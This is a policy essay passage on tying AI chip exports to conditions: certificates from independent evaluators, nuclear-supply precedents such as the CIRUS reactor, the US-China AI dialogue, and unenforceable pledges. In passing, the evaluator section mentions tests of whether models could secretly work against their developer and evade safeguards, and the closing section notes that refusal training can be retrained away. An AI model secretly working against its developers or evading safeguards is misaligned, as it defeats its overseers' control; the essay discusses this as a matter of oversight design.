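The supplier now only has to check the date on the developer's certificate, rather than detect a breach or prove who was responsible. A developer that refused to cooperate or withheld documents would hurt itself, because the evaluator would not renew its certificate. Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies would also have to ask for certificates, at least from customers that rent more than about 1,000 chips.

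Most of the system needed for independent model evaluation does not exist yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Anthropic (2026) treats licensing evaluators as a job for the US federal government.

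The certificate is useful only if the evaluator is independent of the developer, has enough access to find problems, applies a clear standard, and decides quickly. The largest trial of these conditions so far began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "embedded evaluators", outside experts with continuing access to a company much like that of its employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

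The companies have kept these promises to different degrees. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations, which the blogger thezvi details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

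| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | That run only; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
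| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Independence and access

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of the evaluation team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on the companies for access to their models. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

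These evaluators can still criticize developers. In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But no chip deliveries depended on that review. If a developer could lose 10,000 chips a month because of an unfavorable review, it would have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

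The government or the supplier should therefore assign the evaluator, and could pay it from a fee on chip sales. At the reported price of $27,000 each, 75,000 H200s cost about $2 billion, so a 0.5% fee would raise about $10 million. Whoever assigns the evaluators would also need to rotate them among developers every few years, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing one developer.

Evaluators' access varies even more than their independence. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is much more restrictive because SecureBio needs permission to publish.

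Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

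Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the rules make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for firing them involved improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety, which could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. A supply contract could prohibit the developer from punishing staff for answering an accredited evaluator's questions.

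Even good access is of limited use without enough time and people. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, Mother Jones reports.

### A clear standard and a prompt decision

These evaluators write reports and don't have to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic passes. That is sensible while the methods are so uncertain, but a supplier can't stop a shipment over a report because parts of it are worrying. According to The Decoder, Amodei has compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass a technical inspection before they can fly, and wants a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Unlike AI evaluators, aircraft inspectors know fairly precisely what makes an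 aircraft unsafe.

Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Those tests would have missed agents that broke into another company's computers. The standard would need regular revision by someone other than the developers it applies to.

A certificate could start with questions that have clearer answers. Did the developer let the evaluator test every model it uses, including internal ones? Did it report serious incidents within a set period, such as three days? Do its chips keep the model weights encrypted? A developer could answer yes to all three and still build a dangerous model, but the evaluator would at least know about the model and could warn the government.

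Apollo's assessment takes four months. If deliveries continue in the meantime, a buyer that receives 10,000 chips a month will have another 40,000 by the time Apollo finishes. If they stop, an honest developer loses four months of supply and has less reason to stay honest. The evaluator could issue temporary certificates for 30 days at a time while the developer cooperates. Deliveries should also stop automatically when a certificate lapses, because government action can be slow. The US government banned Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia did.

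Illinois will require audits from 2028 under SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. A legal duty is more durable than OpenAI's pilot agreements because the company can't let it expire. But the audits' value to a supplier will depend on the same four conditions. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will face the same pressure as METR and Apollo. If they see only documents the company selects, they could miss another case like Hugging Face. If they report once a year, a developer could release several models between audits.

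Auditing developers against their own rules would leave another gap. California and New York already require leading developers to publish a safety framework, but a company could weaken its framework and still pass an audit a month later. Illinois also can't easily audit a developer in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen, whereas a supplier can refuse to sell chips to any developer that lacks a certificate.

### A promise that the developer can rewrite

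Anthropic used to promise that, without adequate safeguards, it would delay developing or releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 it added an exception, and it now says it will hold back such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

The new wording makes the promise almost impossible to enforce because it depends on whether Anthropic itself believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would have to show that the company was lying about what it believed. The old promise was firmer, but Anthropic had made it only to the public, so it could change the text without anyone's consent.

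Anthropic has also made smaller changes to its safety roadmap. In July 2026 it declared that one of its publications had fulfilled a policy goal. Two days later it reworded the 90-day deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The 90 days used to start when the text changed internally, but now start when a model trained on it is used. These changes may be harmless, but Anthropic made them alone and also judged whether it had met its goals.

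A supply contract could fix the commitment's wording at signing, so that Anthropic would need the supplier's agreement to add an exception. The contract could define a significant lead by the results of named tests or let the evaluator decide. It could also define a pause, for example as the developer stopping both training and internal use of the model until the evaluator approves the safeguards. The supplier would hold back the next shipment during the pause, but only someone inside the developer's company could confirm that the chips already delivered had stopped training the model.

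Nvidia might agree to weaken the promise, though, because it would lose sales during a long pause. A government could write the pause into the licence instead, but governments also change their policies.

A condition on all sales of advanced American chips would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which a better-worded promise from Anthropic could not do. Anthropic's exception reflects the fear that less careful rivals will overtake it if it pauses alone. If its rivals faced the same condition, a company that paused after a failed evaluation would be at less of a disadvantage. Chinese developers that use Huawei's chips could still continue, and Anthropic could fairly ask what happens if they catch up.

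The government may not need conditions on chip supply to regulate American developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The department cited national security but did not explain the danger. The order applied directly to the models, even on chips Anthropic was already using, which stopping deliveries can't do. Washington has no such power over a developer in another country that trains its own models on imported chips, so a certificate tied to the next shipment would add more there.

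## Arms-control undertakings

A developer's promises cover its own models. A state can also make promises about its army, its companies and its dealings with other states. In return for chips, it might give four undertakings:

- It will not use the chips, or models trained on them, for military purposes.
- It will not pass either of them to third parties.
- It will not develop AI above an agreed level of capability, or let its companies do so.
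- It will let inspectors check that it is keeping its other promises.

### Objects and purposes

Some of these promises concern objects, such as chips, servers and buildings. An inspector can count them and compare the total with what the state declared. Other promises concern purposes, which an inspector cannot check by counting.

| Undertaking | What it concerns | What an inspector could check |
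|---|---|---|
| The chips stay with the buyer | Objects | Serial numbers at the declared sites |
| Models trained on the chips stay with the buyer | Files that anyone can copy | How well the buyer guards them, but not how many copies exist |
| No AI above an agreed capability | A property of a model | Test results, or the size of training runs as a rough substitute |
| Acceptance of inspection | The buyer's conduct towards inspectors | Whether the inspectors got in |
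| No military use | A purpose | Customers, contracts and software, if the buyer shows them |

A promise about objects can work well between friendly states. In 2022 Germany wanted to send Ukraine Swiss ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank, but it had promised not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss permission. Switzerland refused, and Germany kept its promise. The arms company Rheinmetall then set up a production line in Germany, so Ukraine got Gepard ammunition without needing Swiss consent.

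A promise not to transfer AI models is much harder to check than a promise not to transfer chips, because a state can give away a copy of a model and keep the original. The copy is also easy to carry, since even the 405-billion-weight Llama model takes up only about 810 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A limit on capability is even harder to define. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might let a country develop advanced AI only after other countries had approved its safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe. They use the size of training runs as a substitute because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case would have to prove.

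A supplier can sometimes enforce a limit on how chips are used by supplying only chips that are incapable of the prohibited use. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can do only certain kinds of AI work, such as inference. A buyer that held only inference chips could not use them for training. But no chip design can limit a buyer to civilian uses, because it cannot distinguish a hospital's questions from an army's.

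### The pledge of no military use

An American company that applies to sell H200s to China under the January 2026 rule must certify that the chips won't serve a military end use. US export regulations define that term to cover both building the goods into a weapon and using them to support the operation, maintenance, development or production of military equipment.

A Chinese internet company might use H200s to train a model to recognise objects in satellite photographs. An insurer could then use the model to estimate storm damage, while the air force uses a copy to look for enemy hangars. The company would have trained the model the same way if the air force had never asked for it. The air force can run its copy on Huawei chips in its own building, so the H200s need never process a military photograph. Whether the company has broken the pledge depends on what it knew at the time and how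 broadly a lawyer reads the definition.

The company may not know that it has a military user. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which any army can download. Meta's terms for its Llama models also forbade military use, but in 2024 it emerged that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one for military intelligence work and described it in a published paper. Meta could do little except object, because the researchers already had the weights.

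Critics of the January rule made two complaints, according to Mint. The first was that officials might be unable to approve any shipments if they applied the rule strictly. The second was that the likely buyers include companies with links to the Chinese military, such as Tencent, so their guarantees could prove ineffective. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. Both complaints are fair, because the rule's broad definition would exclude nearly every large Chinese technology company and is too vague to enforce once the chips have arrived.

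A company also can't promise much on behalf of its government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A cloud company that intended to keep the army off its H200s might have to give the army access, and might not be free to tell Nvidia.

Someone other than the supplier would have to provide evidence of a breach, and researchers can find some of it in public documents. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records for 2020, and nearly all were American designs. But a military that knows foreigners read its purchase records can stop publishing them, and the records would not show that it was renting chips or using a downloaded model.

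An employee might report a breach but could go to prison for revealing state secrets. An intelligence agency might intercept a message about a breach but would hesitate to show it to Nvidia or the buyer, since that could expose the source. The US government could refuse the next licence without giving a reason, but then the buyer could not tell whether it had lost its supply because it broke the pledge or because US policy had changed. Other buyers would learn little about the consequences of cheating.

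### Canada, India and the peaceful explosion

Suppliers of nuclear technology once relied on the same kind of pledge. In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as part of an aid programme. India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction, under a contract that limited use of the water to peaceful research and atomic energy. No international inspectors would visit the reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, did not yet exist.

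The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960 near Bombay. Like other reactors of its type, it turned some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used as reactor fuel or as the core of a bomb. India built its own plant nearby to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

The suppliers told India how they interpreted its promise, but India did not accept their interpretation. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard a nuclear explosion, even one for a peaceful purpose, as a permitted use of plutonium from the reactor. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that such an explosion would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event.

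On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful experiment, with possible uses in mining and earth-moving, and said it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and extracting gas, and the parties to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to share the benefits of such explosions. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, admitted that the test was "not all that peaceful".

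The explosion was easy to detect, since seismographs recorded it and India announced it. The dispute was over whether it was a breach. Examining the crater could not settle this, because a peaceful nuclear explosive and a bomb work in the same way.

The United States also had trouble establishing whether its heavy water had contributed to the test, because heavy water from different sources is hard to tell apart and India by then had some of its own. The State Department at first told Congress that India had not used the American heavy water to make the plutonium, then conceded in 1976 that it probably had.

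Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 test and ended it permanently in May 1976. This was a serious loss for India, which had to finish building a second large Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan without Canadian help. But Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran on Indian-made fuel until 2010.

### How suppliers came to require inspection

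In 1975 seven governments began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. They were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's first guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, improved on India's pledge by requiring buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, and to let the IAEA inspect the imported items.

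The buyer did not have to let inspectors into its other facilities, so it could run an imported reactor under inspection while making plutonium for bombs in one it had built itself. Canada closed this gap in its own policy in 1976, and the United States did so by law in 1978. But suppliers that acted alone risked losing business to others. When the American law prevented further fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur power station, France took over the supply in 1982.

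In 1992 all members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. To import a reactor or its fuel, a state without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used no imported equipment.

In 1956 Canada relied on India's word about what it would do with the reactor. Under the 1992 rule, a supplier had to check whether the buyer had an inspection agreement with the IAEA, which anyone could look up. The supplier no longer had to judge the buyer's intentions or argue over the meaning of "peaceful". The inspectors then checked whether all the plutonium and uranium was where it should be.

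The rule has not always worked. Iraq accepted full-scope safeguards long before 1992 but secretly worked on a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The world learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later asked states for wider access, including to places they had not declared. The suppliers have also made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group exempted India from the full-scope condition, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and kept its military reactors closed to inspectors.

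### Counting plutonium and counting computation

Under a similar rule for AI, buyers could receive advanced chips only if they allowed inspection of all their AI data centres. This would help with a weakness of caps on computing power, because inspectors would count Huawei's chips and smuggled ones as well as those Nvidia had sold. Whether the rule would work depends on how closely AI chips resemble nuclear goods.

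Nuclear inspectors rely on material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. They calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

For example, a store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

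The same formula works better for chips, because they have serial numbers and an inspector can count them exactly. Measurements of the plutonium in a processing plant always contain some error, because part of it is dissolved in tanks and stuck to the insides of pipes. In a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, which is enough for ten bombs.

A chip is more like a reactor than like plutonium. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. If CIRUS ran at its full power of 40 megawatts for 60 per cent of the year, it made almost 9 kg (40 × 219 days × 1 gram). An inspector who knew how much heat it had produced could ask to see the corresponding amount of plutonium, either in the used fuel or in a store.

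Computation offers no such check. Training one large model could use as much electricity as answering customers' queries for a year, and the calculations leave no residue for inspectors to weigh. A trained model can also be copied, so finding it in the declared building doesn't prove there isn't another copy at an air base.

Breaches would also be harder to notice. A state can build a nuclear bomb in secret, but a full-power test produces seismic waves that other states can detect. Using AI to plan an air campaign produces no comparable signal. In most AI incidents that have come to light so far, a victim noticed a break-in. When a military uses a model to improve its supply routes, there is no such victim to report it.

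### Suppliers, ageing and inspectors

Conditions on chip supply are easier to agree on than conditions on nuclear supply were, because fewer governments are involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and decides by consensus, whereas the United States alone can bind Nvidia, AMD and many foreign companies that use American technology. But the nuclear group included the Soviet Union from the start, so the two sides in the Cold War agreed not to undercut each other. China has made no such commitment for Huawei's chips.

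Second, chips age much faster than reactors. India could do without Canada because CIRUS still made plutonium as well in its thirtieth year as when it was new. A buyer of AI chips that loses its supply will fall behind within a few years. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The remark shows how quickly chips lose their value, but it also weakens the supplier's leverage, because buyers who expect to get the chips later anyway have less to gain by accepting conditions.

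The lack of an inspectorate is a much bigger problem. No international body has the right to enter AI data centres. In 1992, by contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for 35 years and had trained inspectors, standard agreements and a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed to them, and could often make up for technical methods that aren't ready.

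The full-scope condition does not apply to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, including China, and they never accepted inspection of everything in return for imports. The nuclear precedent therefore suggests that the United States could ask for full-scope inspection from Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which make no advanced AI chips. It gives much less reason to expect the same from China, which makes its own AI chips and has bought few H200s.

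Supply controls could still help a future agreement with China. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls keep AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to join for inspections to work. They also mention an alternative strategy, in which the United States keeps a large enough lead and protects its models from theft. It could then limit the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while, without an agreement. A government that follows this strategy will want to withhold chips altogether rather than supply them in exchange for commitments.

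### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

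At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments gave the dialogue a modest purpose, to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese version, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

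By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. These rules would be useful for verification, because a government can't answer for incidents it never hears about. But each government would report only its own country's incidents, and the other couldn't check whether any had been left out.

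According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help each country test its own models, but it would not let either country's evaluators test the other's.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems,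 according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even if both presidents meant the same thing in Shenzhen, their armies would have to work out what it requires. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision, but may only be agreeing with the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to humans. An inspector would need access to command posts and military software to check any of this, which neither army is likely to allow.

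Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The statements they had published by late November did not mention inspectors, declarations of chips or access to data centres. The two governments scheduled the next session for 27 November, again as part of their trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

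The two governments have not made any of this a condition of chip supply either. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips, and Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use. Keeping the two subjects apart may protect the talks from trade disputes, but it also means that the understanding includes no cut to China's chip supply as a penalty for breaking it.

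The United States would find it hard to add such a condition now. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for H200s, and China can retaliate. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump declared in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which probably rules out an international inspectorate while he is in office.

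### Enforcing a state's promises

As long as a state wants more chips, a supplier can enforce two of its promises largely by itself, to admit inspectors and not to pass chips to third parties. The supplier can notice when the state refuses an inspection or a chip is missing, and can hold the registered buyer responsible. This is more likely to work with a state that depends on American chips than with China. The supplier would have to send its own inspectors until an international body existed, which some states would resent.

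Suppliers can also stop deliveries to punish breaches that inspectors or evaluators find, such as a model that exceeds a capability limit or a secret data centre that a state left out of its declaration. The agreement should specify in advance which findings trigger this and how soon deliveries must stop. Otherwise, the state can offer one supplier a large order to hold out for more proof, and finish training its model while the suppliers argue about the evidence.

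Neither the supplier nor an inspector with access only to civilian data centres can check whether a state is keeping its promises to avoid military use and to keep military decisions under human control. Nor can they check what happens to copies of a model that have left the data centre. As a partial remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for present-day systems after a few years of research. But a state that has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

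## What unenforceable conditions are worth

A buyer that promises to "develop AI responsibly" gives up nothing, because no supplier could show that the buyer had broken the promise. A pledge not to use the chips for military purposes is more precise, but once the chips have arrived, the buyer can break it with almost as little risk. Governments still ask for such promises, and people who work on export controls disagree about whether the promises help.

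A gesture is a supply condition whose breach the supplier could not detect or would not punish. Detecting a breach here means learning of it by a planned method, such as an inspection or a mandatory report, rather than through a lucky leak. A gesture has a p close to zero in the inequality p × L > G, so the size of the loss the supplier threatens barely matters.

### Conditions that look like gestures

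The rule on H200 exports to China requires the exporter to certify that its sales won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity those customers need. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) points out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security can't verify either promise on its own. An American company with a late order has a reason to complain, though it would have to connect the delay to the Chinese sales. A foundry such as TSMC has no similar reason to tell the Bureau how it divides its capacity. American customers can therefore at least partly check the promise about delays, but the promise about capacity is only symbolic unless the Bureau can see foundries' order books.

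Other conditions are weak only because the equipment or law they need is not ready. In April 2026 the Chip Security Act, which includes location checks, was still before Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A promise to keep chips in Malaysia was hard to enforce then, but the mechanism that would change this was already known. A contract that relies on a future mechanism should name it, set a deadline for the buyer to install it, and include a penalty for missing the deadline. Otherwise a supplier could defend any unenforceable condition by saying that someone may invent a way to check it.

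| Kind of condition | Example | What the contract needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | No army will use a copy of the buyer's model | No known clause would make it enforceable |
| Enforceable later | The chips stay in the declared country | A named mechanism, a date, and a penalty for missing the date |
| Others can check | An evaluator tests each new model | A duty on the evaluator to tell the supplier |

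### Liability for lying

One argument for a supplier asking for a promise it can't enforce is that the buyer has to sign it, and the supplier can punish a lie more easily than the conduct behind it. The clearest case is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading American investigators. The agreement also included a suspended seven-year ban on dealing in American exports, which the government could activate if ZTE broke the agreement or broke the law again (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

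ZTE had told the Bureau of Industry and Security in letters that it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the shipments. On 2 February 2018, the US government asked ZTE to report those employees' current jobs, pay and bonuses, according to *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*. The Bureau says ZTE admitted on 6 March that its letters had been false. The Bureau activated the ban on 15 April. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it said it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened on its behalf, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.

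The Bureau punished ZTE severely for lying about whether managers in Shenzhen had lost their bonuses, which no official in Washington could have seen. But the lie was unusually easy to prove, because it concerned past events recorded in the payroll. A pledge of no military use concerns the future, and a buyer that changes its mind a year later did not lie when it signed. US export rules partly address this by treating a certification as a continuing statement, so the signer must tell the Bureau if the facts or its intentions change.

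The Bureau would still have to prove that the signer knew the certification was false. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, thinks this would be difficult or impossible under the H200 rule. If a Chinese cloud company lies about its users, Nvidia, which signs the certification, can say it believed the customer.

A false statement to a private supplier can also be a crime in the buyer's own country. Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes a case against three men who allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that companies in the Aperia group would be the end users of servers they were buying. The alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025. Prosecutors say the case involves $390 million of transactions (The Star, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*,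 2025). They also charged three companies with a total of eight counts on 6 July 2026, according to Singapore Law Watch.

Although these charges are unproven, they show why an American supplier might want a signature even from a customer that American courts can't easily reach. Singapore has no duty to enforce American export controls, but it enforces its own law against fraud, and the charges rest on what the buyers told their suppliers.

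### Records, leaks and norms

ZTE's case also supports the argument that a promise makes the buyer keep evidence. Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018) notes that the Bureau apparently discovered the false statements only after it asked for documents. The 2017 settlement required ZTE to report periodically, so ZTE couldn't simply ignore the request.

A company keeps payroll records for its own reasons, but within weeks it may delete the logs of what its chips were computing. A vague promise to develop AI responsibly wouldn't require it to keep those logs. The supplier has to specify which records the buyer must keep and for how long. That requirement is enforceable because a missing record is itself a breach, and the supplier would get the same benefit from it without the vague promise.

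A promise can also give the supplier grounds to act when somebody else reveals a breach. In March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE had sold Iran's main telephone company a surveillance system that included American products. ZTE's US lawyer then told the FBI that colleagues were planning a cover-up. The $1.19 billion penalty came five years later. In Singapore, police arrested the three men weeks after Bloomberg reported on a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through intermediaries there, according to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). The timing doesn't prove that the report led to the arrests.

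A government can often act on a diversion of chips without showing that anyone broke a promise. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The United States put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025, which it can do to any company it considers a threat to national security. A promise matters more to a seller such as Nvidia, which may have to show a breach of contract before it can cancel a paid order.

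Leaks are a poor deterrent by themselves. If a buyer would gain $2 billion from a breach and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a leak, the threatened loss would have to exceed $40 billion to deter it.

Finally, a weak condition might establish a norm that later rules strengthen. The Bureau's demands on customer checks have developed somewhat like this, from the warning signs of May 2025 to the certifications of January 2026 and the compulsory records of November. India's peaceful-use pledge of 1956 also came before stricter nuclear export rules. But in both cases governments tightened the rules after the weaker ones had failed, so they might have done the same without the early promises.

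### The case against gestures

Most of the recent criticism of weak conditions concerns the H200. In January 2026, Mint reported that some sceptics thought the Chinese buyers' security guarantees "could prove toothless". CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", and McGuire warns that they create "a false sense of security".

A false sense of security does harm if it makes officials check less. The Bureau has little capacity to make up for a false promise. IAPS repeats a description of the Bureau's enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the rules would rely on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their customers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. At the same hearing, Representative Brian Mast praised the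 customer checks as "significant". If unenforceable conditions persuade a legislator to support a sale, they do more harm than having no conditions.

It is hard to show that unenforceable conditions led the US to approve H200 sales to China. Trump announced the sales on 8 December 2025, five weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions, so the published conditions did not cause his decision. They probably made it easier to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, described the policy as selling "under controlled conditions" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Nvidia called it "a thoughtful balance", according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. To avoid approving a sale because of unenforceable conditions, a government can remove them from the draft licence and ask whether it would still approve the sale.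 McGuire, who would ban all AI chip exports to China, still considers the H200 restrictions better than none.

Weak conditions can also use up bargaining power. In early February 2026, Nvidia had not yet accepted proposed terms that included customer checks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company "must live with" the licence terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). The government could have put some of that effort into location verification, which CNAS suggests as a partial remedy for diversion. This objection is weaker when the buyer would have refused anything stronger, because then the supplier gave up nothing to get the promise.

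Unenforceable conditions may do the most harm by weakening the supplier's other conditions. The supplier in the earlier example acts on half of the breaches it traces, which keeps p just above the 20 per cent it needs. If buyers see it ignore several known breaches and conclude that it will act on only a quarter of those it traces, p falls to 10.5 per cent. Conditions that used to deter breaches then stop doing so, even though the supplier's inspectors are as good as before.

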